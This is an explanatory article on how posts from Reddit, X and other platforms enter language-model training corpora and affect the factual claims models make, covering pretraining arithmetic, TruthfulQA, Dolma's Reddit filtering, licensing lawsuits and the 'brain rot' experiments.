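# How the social platforms in a training corpus shape a model's factual beliefs

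## What is a model's factual belief, and how does training text create it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. Developers train these models on a corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. Much of that text comes from the public web, including social platforms such as Reddit, X, Facebook and YouTube. People there report facts, pass on rumours, joke and argue, and all of it can end up in the corpus. How much this mixture affects what a model later states as fact depends first on how training turns text into answers.

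### From counts to probabilities

Software first splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as fitting a probability distribution to the distribution of text. In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant.

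Take the old belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 sentences that open with "Cracking your knuckles", of which 700 go on "does not cause arthritis" and 300 go on "causes arthritis". The two versions part at a single token, "does" or "causes". If the model gives the true continuation a probability of *q* and the false one the rest, its average penalty over the 1,000 sentences (the cross-entropy, which is the standard measure) is

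$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and rises to 1.39 at *q* = 0.99, because the 300 false sentences then add much more to it. It is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is exactly 0.7, the true version's share of the corpus. If the counts were swapped, training would move the model to *q* = 0.3 by the same arithmetic.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most likely token, it will print the true sentence every time when the true version has a probability of 0.7, and the false one every time at 0.3. If it draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, it will print the false version in three answers out of ten at 0.7. Near an even split, a small change in how often each version appears in the training text can reverse the usual answer.

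Different falsehoods about the same fact also split probability among themselves. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a case where half the statements are correct and the other half are divided among several false versions. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false one a fraction of that, so the correct answer is more probable than any single false one. A rumour that circulates in one fixed form does not have its probability divided this way.

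Real models behave roughly as the arithmetic suggests. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained four models of about one to four billion parameters (weights) on contradictory answers to the same questions. The two answers ended up almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.41 on average in GPT-2 XL and about 0.37 each in Qwen3 4B. An answer that was not contradicted got 0.60 to 0.66.

Besides tracking how often a claim appears, a model has to connect different wordings of it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had shown it in several sentence patterns. A model may therefore learn less from a thousand identical reposts than from a smaller number of posts that each word the claim differently. This is an inference, since those experiments used synthetic text.

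A model can also give a false answer because the corpus contains little about the subject, so a false answer doesn't show that the corpus contained the falsehood. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even when every training sentence is true, because a model fitted to the style of factual statements will also generate plausible ones it has no basis for. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

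### Belief as behaviour

Here, a factual belief means a claim that a model asserts or acts on across many differently worded prompts. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. Similarly, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, counts a model as having a belief when its answers to related questions agree. Larger models give consistent answers more often.

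In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether treating a model as having beliefs helps predict its answers. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 different prompts per case, some asking for a probability and most for a decision. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. Weak models' answers were much less consistent. These results support attributing beliefs to strong models, but the cases depended largely on evidence in the prompt and only partly on anything learned from a corpus. A single answer is also an unreliable measure of belief. In two models they examined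 more closely, about half the variation in probability estimates for the same case came from the reasoning text the model had generated beforehand.

Researchers measure a factual belief in three main ways. In a direct probe, they ask the model about the fact or compare the probabilities it gives to rival answers, such as "Paris" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". In an open-ended test, they ask for something less specific, such as a summary or briefing, and a reader checks whether the claim appears in it. In a decision test, they give the model a task whose correct outcome depends on the fact, without asking for the fact itself.

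These measures can disagree for ordinary reasons. A comparison between Paris and Berlin covers only those two names, but a model answering freely may write a third name, or both. Open-ended answers also depend on the model's habits of hedging, refusing or leaving a subject out. Decisions depend on more than the fact itself, and a shift in probability too small to change the top answer can still change the decision. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required more certainty before acting when the same choice was framed as a bet. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found mismatches in both directions between the facts that models stated and the decisions they made. Most earlier studies of false training documents measured only the model's answers, so they provide little evidence about decisions.

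### How often a fact appears

If probabilities follow counts, a model should recall common facts better than rare ones. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked this through the training of OLMo-7B, whose developers published its training corpus, Dolma, and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps up to step 50,000 and then every 5,000 up to step 400,000, when the model had processed about 1.7 trillion tokens. They measured how common a fact was by counting the documents in Dolma that mention both its subject and its answer, such as France and Paris.

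English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and barely rose afterwards. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall also formed early. It was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but was 0.95 by step 30,000 and 0.93 at step 400,000.

Those correlations describe rates of recall, and frequency is much worse at predicting whether a model will recall a particular fact. Liu and colleagues tried predicting that the model would recall any fact that appeared in more than a certain number of documents. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents. Among the 914 English facts whose names match no other language's version, this rule was right 82.2% of the time, but always predicting success would have been right 81.7% of the time, because the model recalled most of those facts.

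The exceptions are mostly outside English. The model correctly recalled 209 facts in Arabic and 248 in Ukrainian that fell below the cut-off for their language. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. The exceptions are concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where a lucky guess is also more likely.

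OLMo-7B is small by current standards, and evidence on larger models is less direct because their developers rarely publish the training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They estimated how often each topic appeared in the training data from the number of published works on it. Across 16 models of known size, from one billion to 405 billion parameters, size accounted for 42% of the variation in reference quality and topic frequency for another 18%. The gap between common and rare topics is smaller in larger models, but it remains. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout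 in rural areas.

Both studies are correlational. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited training documents and retrained on them. Their results support a causal role for names appearing together but leave part of recall unexplained. Liu and colleagues, like Smith and colleagues, tested the recall of true information, and a count of documents that mention two names does not distinguish denials from assertions. These recall studies did not test whether models learn frequent falsehoods, such as those in false posts, the same way they learn frequent facts, though one would expect them to.

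### TruthfulQA and the imitation of human error

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was an early attempt to test whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories from health to conspiracy theories, are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3, then among the largest language models, replied that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues called such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high likelihood under the model's training text. This happens when the text repeats the misconception more often than the correction. Pretraining rewards a good match to what people write, so the answer is not an error by that standard.

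By this reasoning, models that better imitate their training text should be less truthful, and in 2021 they were. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful in their families. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest said something about glass reflecting light.

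Lin and colleagues tested whether the questions were simply confusing. When they changed one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. This is good evidence for imitation, but it is indirect, since it rests on patterns in the answers and not on a count of false statements in a corpus. The 58% doesn't estimate everyday accuracy, because Lin and colleagues threw out questions that GPT-3 consistently got right when they were writing the test.

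Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now tend to score highest on TruthfulQA, and that scores no longer seem to fall as models get larger, even in models without post-training. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that the popular multiple-choice version of the benchmark was flawed, because a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it with the question hidden.

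Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, and found that models ranked much as before. The wording of the answers in this version also hints at which one is true. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and a classifier that uses only six such surface features picks the true answer 68.9% of the time. On the paper's cleaned set of 476 pairs, its accuracy falls to 52.2%, close to chance. A high TruthfulQA score today may therefore partly reflect the use of such cues, but the idea of an imitative falsehood does not depend on the scores.

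### Four places an answer can come from

The models in the 2021 tests answered from their weights and a short prompt. A current chatbot can use more information than that, so a false answer about knuckles could have any of four origins.

A model's answer to a factual question could come from what pretraining left in its weights. It could also come from retrieval, where the system fetches web pages or posts while answering and adds them to the prompt. The developer's instructions, which the user normally does not see, could have steered the answer. Or post-training could have changed which of several learned answers the model tends to give. Pretraining and post-training both alter the weights, so telling their effects apart requires a copy of the model from before post-training. Retrieval and instructions do not change the weights.

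Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied how models answer when the prompt contradicts what they memorised in training. For example, they told 31 models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim made the false answer more likely in every model. Rephrasing the question could change how often a model relied on memory by 80 percentage points or more. The largest model had 32 billion parameters and none of the models searched the web, so applying these results to commercial chatbots with live search is an inference.

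There is less evidence on how instructions affect a model's answers. In the TruthfulQA experiments, a prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful raised its share of truthful answers but barely changed the share that were both truthful and informative. Since "no comment" counted as truthful, the instruction seems mainly to have led the model to make fewer claims.

Post-training makes some models rely more on memory relative to the prompt, and others less. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The evidence is clearer that post-training reduces popular misconceptions. Evans and colleagues found that models without post-training score well below chat models on TruthfulQA, even when their general ability is similar, and Kalai and colleagues cite several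 studies in which post-training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A falsehood that is frequent in the corpus can therefore appear in the pretrained model's answers but seldom in those of the chatbot built from it.

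## Which social platforms are in training data, and how do they get there?

How often a claim appears in a corpus depends partly on which platforms' posts the developer collected and how many remained after cleaning. Developers can get posts from crawls of the public web, bulk archives, paid licences or a platform they own. Researchers have documented in some detail how Reddit posts get into training data, but there are hardly any published figures for X, Facebook and YouTube.

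### Web crawls

Most of the text in a typical corpus comes from web pages, usually from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists Common Crawl among the large general collections that most models first train on.

Common Crawl does not log in to the sites it visits, so it misses private Facebook posts, closed groups and whatever X shows only to logged-in users. It also saves pages without running their scripts, so it misses comments that load after a page opens, such as those on YouTube. It can still collect public forum threads, blogs and news articles that quote social media posts.

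In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a classifier on 25,000 hand-labelled web pages and used it to sort documents from more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots into 11 types. Over 65% of the documents were news articles, blogs, or websites of companies, organisations and individuals. Conversational text was sparse.

That finding only approximates a count of social media posts, because the conversational type included podcast and talk-show transcripts but excluded comments on social media and blogs, which had a separate type. The classifier's labels matched human labels 79.5% of the time on pages held back for testing, and the study gives no breakdown by platform.

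Most of what Common Crawl saves never reaches a training corpus. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) cut 175.1 terabytes of Common Crawl data to 27.7 by keeping only English pages and removing repeated paragraphs, then applied further filters.

### How Dolma turned Reddit threads into documents

Dolma is the training corpus for OLMo-7B, the model whose recall of facts Liu and colleagues tracked during training. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI published both the corpus and the software used to prepare it, so outsiders can see how its Reddit posts were processed.

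Reddit supplied 89 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 80 billion, which would be 2.6%.) Posts are short, at about 190 words on average, so Reddit's share of the documents is higher, at 8.6%. Reddit supplied about 20 times as many tokens as Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which together supplied 4.3 billion.

The posts came from Pushshift, a project that copied Reddit in bulk and released monthly files. The files covered 2005 to March 2023 and held both submissions, which open a thread, and comments, which reply to a submission or to another comment. Because these replies make a thread branch, Soldaini and colleagues had to decide how to split it into documents.

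Soldaini and colleagues tried three formats for submissions and comments, training models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. The first format made every submission and comment a separate document. The second joined comments from the same thread into a dialogue but kept submissions separate. The third put a whole thread into one document, with indentation to show who was replying to whom. Models trained on the first format did best on a set of eight tests, mostly of common sense, reading and science. The team suspected that the extra formatting hurt performance, but left the question for later work.

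The tests measured general ability, not whether a model repeats false claims, which the choice of format could affect. Suppose one user writes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and another replies with a correction. Under the format that Dolma adopted, these become two unrelated documents, so the claim appears without the correction. If the reply calls the claim a myth without restating it, nothing in that document shows what the myth is.

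Soldaini and colleagues then removed comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400 and anything over 40,000. Five hundred characters is about 85 words, so this excluded one-line rumours and jokes, and most bare denials. A standard 280-character post on X would also have been too short.

They also removed comments with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below three. They reasoned that low scores are more common deep in a thread and on content likely to provoke emotional arguments. But votes show approval, and readers can approve of something false. This rule would keep a popular myth and might remove a correction posted late and deep in the thread.

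Dolma also left out 26,123 subreddits, the forums that make up Reddit, each with its own topic and moderators. The list combined several existing records of banned subreddits with any in which more than 10% of posts carried a "not safe for work" tag. Dolma also excluded individual posts that their authors had deleted or marked as adult, that moderators had removed, or that contained personal details such as phone numbers. None of these filters checked whether a post was true, so a subreddit full of bad health advice would have stayed in as long as Reddit had not banned it.

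The last step removed exact copies of whole posts, partly to filter out "copypasta", text that users paste repeatedly as a joke. This changes how often a claim appears in the training data, and so the probabilities a model learns. Deduplication of this kind reduces a rumour that a thousand users copied word for word to a single document, but it does little against a false claim that people retell in their own words, because each version is kept.

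Soldaini and colleagues compared four mixtures of Dolma's sources, but they did not measure how adding Reddit changes a model. All four mixtures left out social media because that part of the corpus was not ready.

### What other corpora did with Reddit

Other developers processed the same Pushshift archive differently. According to Soldaini and colleagues, the corpus for OPT, a model Meta released in 2022, kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut the Reddit data by 66%. Parmar and colleagues also kept one long conversation per post. They replaced usernames with random strings and dropped conversations that an automated tool rated as toxic. In corpora like these, a correction can stay next to the claim it answers if both are in the chosen chain.

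NVIDIA's corpus held 59.1 billion tokens of conversation, mostly from Reddit, with small additions such as Wikipedia talk pages. That is about 5% of its English text and 2.9% of the whole collection of roughly two trillion tokens, which includes other languages and computer code. The close match with Dolma is partly a coincidence, because the two corpora differ in what else they contain. Both figures describe the text available for training, and a developer can sample Reddit at a higher or lower rate than its share of that text.

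Some open corpora have no separate Reddit collection. Falcon's open corpus and the second version of RedPajama consist entirely of Common Crawl pages, so any Reddit text in them came through the crawl. The Allen Institute has moved away from raw Reddit posts. The main pretraining mixture for its Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has no separate Reddit collection, but a later and much smaller training stage includes quiz-style questions and answers that a language model wrote from Reddit posts. This rewriting removes slang and formatting but could carry over factual errors from the original posts.

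Archived social media data has also become harder to get. Pushshift no longer distributes its Reddit files because Reddit changed its API terms, although unofficial copies still circulate.

### When votes choose the web pages

A platform can shape a corpus that contains none of its posts. An early example is WebText, which OpenAI built for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. To find web pages that people had thought worth reading, OpenAI collected the links in Reddit submissions with a score of at least three, then trained on the text of the linked pages. It did not collect the Reddit discussion of those links.

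Reddit's users chose which web pages could enter GPT-2's training corpus. An article they shared and upvoted could get in whether it came from a newspaper or a conspiracy site, while an accurate page that nobody linked to stayed out. A link needed only three points, which reflected whatever users liked about it, such as a funny headline. OpenAI did not train a matching model on pages chosen another way, so it is unknown how much this selection changed GPT-2's factual beliefs.

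The method remained in use after GPT-2. Other groups made open copies of WebText, and the NVIDIA corpus includes 14 billion tokens from one of them, OpenWebText2. These are separate from its 59.1 billion tokens of conversation, so Reddit influenced that corpus in two ways. Some newer quality classifiers use popular Reddit answers as examples of good text, so Reddit votes again affect which pages are chosen from other sites.

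### Licences and platforms that developers own

Developers can also pay for posts. Reddit has agreements that let Google and OpenAI use its content in their AI tools and let Google show it in search results, according to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The investor site Insider Monkey values the Google licence at roughly $60 million a year in *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*.

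A licence is weak evidence of what a training corpus contains, because "use in AI tools" can mean pretraining or a chatbot fetching Reddit threads while answering. The public descriptions don't give the number of posts used in training.

In July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covered reports that Reddit would not renew the agreement under which Google trains models on its content. Investors had hoped for new agreements, but Reddit announced none in its next earnings report. Its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (3 August 2026). Models already trained on Reddit posts will keep what they learned from them even if the licence lapses.

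A developer that owns a platform doesn't need to buy its posts from another company. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and the developer of Grok has the same owner as X. However, owning a platform doesn't prove that a developer trains on its posts. Meta stated that it had left its own users' data out of the pretraining corpus of Llama 2, released in 2023.

### Reddit's lawsuits

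Reddit has also sued companies that it says took posts without paying. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic used automated software to copy users' posts and trained Claude on them. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists five claims under state law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with Reddit's property, interference with its contracts, and unfair competition.

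None of the five is a copyright claim. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the intellectual property lawyer Vivek Jayaram says Reddit wants to avoid a pure copyright fight because such claims are harder to prove. Anthropic argued that the suit was a copyright case under other names and moved it to federal court. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge disagreed and returned the case to San Francisco Superior Court on 30 March 2026. The judge decided only which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic trained on Reddit posts or how many it used.

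The other suit, which Reddit filed in October 2025, concerns a different use of posts. Reddit sued Perplexity, whose product searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds, and three data-scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that the three scrapers harvested its text from Google's search results and that Perplexity bought it from at least one of them (Bloomberg Government, *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, 2025).

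Reddit currently alleges that SerpApi's tool imitates human visitors to get past SearchGuard, a Google system that blocks automated access to search results. Perplexity then allegedly extracts snippets of Reddit posts from those results and stores them in a database that its product uses to answer questions. These allegations describe retrieval, so proving them all would not show that Reddit posts are in a training corpus.

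Perplexity argued in January 2026 that merely buying scraped data breaks no law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). At the end of July, a federal judge in New York let most of Reddit's case against Perplexity and SerpApi go ahead. The main surviving claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Loeb & Loeb note that the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed such a lock, since it allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran them.

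The judge dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, holding that federal copyright law displaces them. In the Anthropic case, the California judge had let claims with the same names continue in state court. US courts have not settled which body of law governs the scraping of posts, and neither case has been decided on the facts.

### What developers do not disclose

Soldaini and colleagues reviewed what the developers of several prominent models had published about their pretraining data. OpenAI had said that GPT-4's data came from the internet and from third-party providers. Google had listed web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversational data for PaLM 2, but not the share of each. The researchers knew "next to nothing" about Claude's data. Meta had given the size of Llama 2's corpus, two trillion tokens, but had not named its sources.

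Meta had been more open about the first LLaMA model, from 2023, and published its full training mixture. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on replies, made up 2% of the mixture, and there was no separate Reddit collection. LLaMA is one of the few well-known models with a published share for any social platform.

The developers of today's leading chatbots do not say which social platforms they drew on, what share of the training data each supplied, what score or length a post needed, whether they trained on threads or single posts, or how often they repeated this text in training. Without these details, nobody outside the companies can work out how much weight a claim on Reddit or X had in pretraining. The 2.9% figure was measured in Dolma, one open corpus, so applying it to GPT or Gemini would be a guess.

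The high percentages that circulate online for Reddit's share of current chatbots' training data have no primary source. Two of the popular ones appear to be misreadings of real numbers. The first, 22%, is the weight OpenAI gave to an enlarged version of WebText when it trained GPT-3 in 2020. That text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, not from their posts. The second, about 40%, comes from charts that spread in 2025 and counted how often chatbots cited Reddit in their answers, which measures retrieval.

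## Does training on social media posts make a model less accurate?

A direct test would train copies of one model on different posts and compare the copies' answers to factual questions. The best-known experiment of this kind used posts from X, but it mainly tested reasoning. Other researchers have come closer to measuring factual accuracy, but mostly with text that came only partly from social platforms.

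### The "brain rot" experiment

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models suffer something like "brain rot", the mental decline that people blame on trivial online content. The study used continual pretraining, which means training a finished model further to predict the next token of new text. The new text came from a collection of one million public posts written on Twitter (now X) between 2021 and 2023.

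The study used two definitions of junk. The first was based on length and engagement, meaning the likes, reposts, replies and quotes a post received. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 of these interactions, while comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no interactions.

The second definition was based on content. The team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each post as junk or high quality. Its instructions listed conspiracy theories, misinformation, unsupported claims, clickbait, spam and boasts about glamorous lifestyles as junk. Accurate, well-sourced or thoughtful posts counted as high quality. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

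The collection held only 1.22 million tokens of long posts that nobody had interacted with, so the team limited every training set to that size. OLMo-7B had processed more than a million times as much text by step 400,000 of its pretraining. The team trained four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B) on the posts, with three passes each. It then briefly trained each model on example requests and answers, a process called instruction tuning, to restore its ability to follow instructions.

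The most quoted result comes from Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from school science. When the prompt asked for written reasoning before the answer, the model scored 72.1% after training on the comparison posts and 57.2% after training on the short, popular ones. Without written reasoning, the score fell less, from 46.2% to 41.6%. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, the score fell from 89.7 to 71.0.

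Xing and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of post in different proportions. With written reasoning, Llama's ARC-Challenge score was 71.2% when junk made up 20% of the tokens, 69.3% at 50%, 64.1% at 80% and 57.2% at 100%. Replacing half the comparison posts with junk therefore lowered the score by less than three points, and replacing the other half lowered it by another twelve. Under the content definition, however, scores stayed between 76.6% and 77.6% until junk made up the whole training set, when they dropped to 67.7%.

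The team then tried to repair the model that had trained only on short, popular posts. Instruction tuning on 50,000 examples, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as those posts, helped more than further training on clean web pages. On ARC-Challenge with written reasoning, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original, compared with 20.0 points before the repair. The gap on RULER shrank more, from 22.9 points to 9.

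### How much of the fall comes from the posts?

All four models declined, but Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive, and its 15-point fall is not typical even within this experiment. On the same test, the difference between training on comparison posts and training on junk was 6.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 4.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B.

The team also tried a larger model, Llama 3 70B. Its ARC-Challenge score without written reasoning fell from 57.8% to 52.7% after training on junk. This is some evidence that size alone doesn't prevent the effect. However, the team compared it with the original model, not with a copy trained on other posts, so the extra training itself could have caused part of the fall.

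Xing and colleagues trained other copies of Llama 3 8B on randomly chosen posts and on C4, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages, using the same number of tokens. The original model in this table received only the final instruction tuning.

| Text used for the extra training | ARC-Challenge, written reasoning | ARC-Challenge, no written reasoning | RULER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 47.5 | 93.9 |
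| Long posts with no interactions | 72.1 | 46.2 | 89.7 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 45.2 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 42.3 | 76.4 |
| Short posts with over 500 interactions | 57.2 | 41.6 | 71.0 |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, training on random posts did about as much harm as training on ordinary web pages. Each lowered the original score by more than ten points, about half as much as short, popular posts did. The short, popular posts therefore lowered the score by between nine and ten points more than either control, rather than 15. On the other two tests, models trained on random posts scored lower than those trained on web pages, especially on RULER. RULER's passages run to about 4,000 tokens, so training on very short documents is a plausible cause.

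The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. At a tenth of the usual rate, the RULER gap between junk and comparison posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, while the gap on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning stayed at about four points. At ten times the usual rate, even the comparison posts badly hurt the model's performance on long texts, cutting its RULER score to 40.3, while junk posts cut it to 11.6.

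The engagement definition also combines two differences, since the junk posts are both shorter and more popular than the comparison posts. Xing and colleagues tested each separately in additional runs with Llama 3 8B. On ARC-Challenge with written reasoning, choosing posts by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for length alone. On RULER, the gap was larger for length (16.9 points) than for popularity (13.7).

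The model never received the interaction counts, so popularity can only have affected it through the wording and subjects of the posts. Limited vocabulary and duplication don't explain the decline, because the junk posts had about as varied a vocabulary as the comparison posts and contained fewer duplicates. The junk posts were angrier, more insulting and more negative, and used "I" and "me" more often, but the experiment did not test whether any of these differences caused the decline. Popular posts may also come from different kinds of account and cover different subjects.

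These numbers don't apply directly to pretraining. Xing and colleagues made the posts the last substantial text each model trained on, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes posts with other text. Their junk set is also unlike a normal sample of the platform, because it contained only posts with more than 500 interactions, which made up just 2.84% of their collection. The set's 30-token limit is roughly 120 characters of English, so nearly all of the junk posts would have been too short to pass Dolma's Reddit rules.

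Xing and colleagues' results for X may not hold for other platforms. They point out that Reddit organises discussion by topic and has longer arguments and explanations. They chose X partly because it offered short posts with public engagement counts, and they left comparisons between platforms for later work.

### Worse reasoning is not the same as false belief

Much of the brain rot evidence is consistent with a model failing science questions because it stops working through them, rather than because it has learned something false. After training on short, popular posts, Llama 3 8B got 501 of 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions wrong. GPT-4o-mini classified 74.8% of those wrong answers as having no reasoning and 11.8%, or about 59, as factual errors.

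A copy trained on short posts chosen without regard to popularity got fewer questions wrong (402), but about a third of those (134) were factual errors. A model that skips its written reasoning will appear to make fewer factual errors, because the classifier has no false statements to find. The comparison therefore doesn't show that popular posts protect a model from false beliefs.

The repair attempts also suggest that the decline occurred partly because the model skipped reasoning it could still do. When GPT-4o-mini criticised the damaged model's answers and the model revised them, skipped reasoning fell to about its original level after six rounds. When the damaged model criticised its own answers, it skipped less reasoning but made more errors overall, because it often missed factual and logical mistakes.

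The smaller fall without written reasoning could partly reflect lost knowledge, but the experiment didn't test whether the models had adopted claims from the posts. A viral post about a celebrity or an election is unlikely to contain a right or wrong answer to a school science question. To measure a change in factual belief, the team would have had to identify false claims in the posts and question the models about those claims before and after training.

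The content definition is more relevant to this question because it counts misinformation and conspiracy theories as junk. Training on posts it classed as junk did less harm than training on those chosen by the definition that ignores truth. Scores on ARC-Challenge with written reasoning fell by 8.9 points in Llama 3 8B, 2.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.7 in Qwen3 4B and 0.3 in Qwen2.5 0.5B. The junk also included spam and lifestyle posts, so these drops can't be attributed to false claims. Xing and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of misinformation.

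### Removing sources from a corpus

Another approach is to leave a source out of pretraining and see what the model does worse without it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes from 22 sources. They grouped the sources into nine domains, then pretrained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on the whole corpus and nine more, each with a different domain left out.

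After pretraining, every model was trained on the same questions and answers, then tested on 27 question-answering datasets. The last column gives the change in average score relative to the model pretrained on all the data.

| Domain removed | Approximate share of the corpus | Change in average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl web pages | 27% | −4.8% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% |
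| Biomedical articles | 15% | −1.2% |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2% |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
| Web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts | 7% | −1.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% |
| "Social" text | 1% | +0.4% |

The domain in the bottom row combined chat logs, film and YouTube subtitles, emails from the energy company Enron, proceedings of the European Parliament and text from the technology forum Hacker News. It contained no YouTube comments and no posts from Reddit, X or Facebook, so it isn't really a test of social media.

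Removing this domain raised the average score slightly, but the effect varied by type of question. Scores fell by 3.7% on questions drawn from the web and by 3.5% on common-sense questions, and rose by 3.5% on academic questions. With only one model for each removal, the 0.4% average gain could easily be chance. It is weak evidence that conversational text does any harm, and it provides no evidence about posts on the main platforms.

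Removing web pages linked from Reddit lowered scores on common-sense questions by 5.8% and on web questions by 4.1%. These pages, which Reddit users had shared and upvoted, came from OpenWebText2, the open copy of GPT-2's WebText. Removing academic papers slightly raised the average score, even though they made up nearly twice as much of the corpus. The Reddit-linked pages were therefore useful for answering questions, although the experiment did not compare them with an equally large random sample of web pages.

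Longpre and colleagues concluded that variety in the training text mattered more than how closely it matched the test. For example, removing Common Crawl's web pages lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, while removing academic papers raised those scores by 2.2%. They suggested that the web pages covered enough academic subjects to make up for the missing papers.

These scores are limited evidence about a model's factual beliefs. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so removing one source also meant training more on the others. Many of the question sets also supply a passage that contains the answer, so a higher score can reflect better reading as well as better recall. The tests did not measure how often a model repeated a popular misconception.

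### Web text and truthfulness across 92 models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) examined the scores of 92 open models on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and other benchmarks. The models had between 11 million and 110 billion parameters and no post-training. Among models of similar size and training length, those that produced more web-like text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA.

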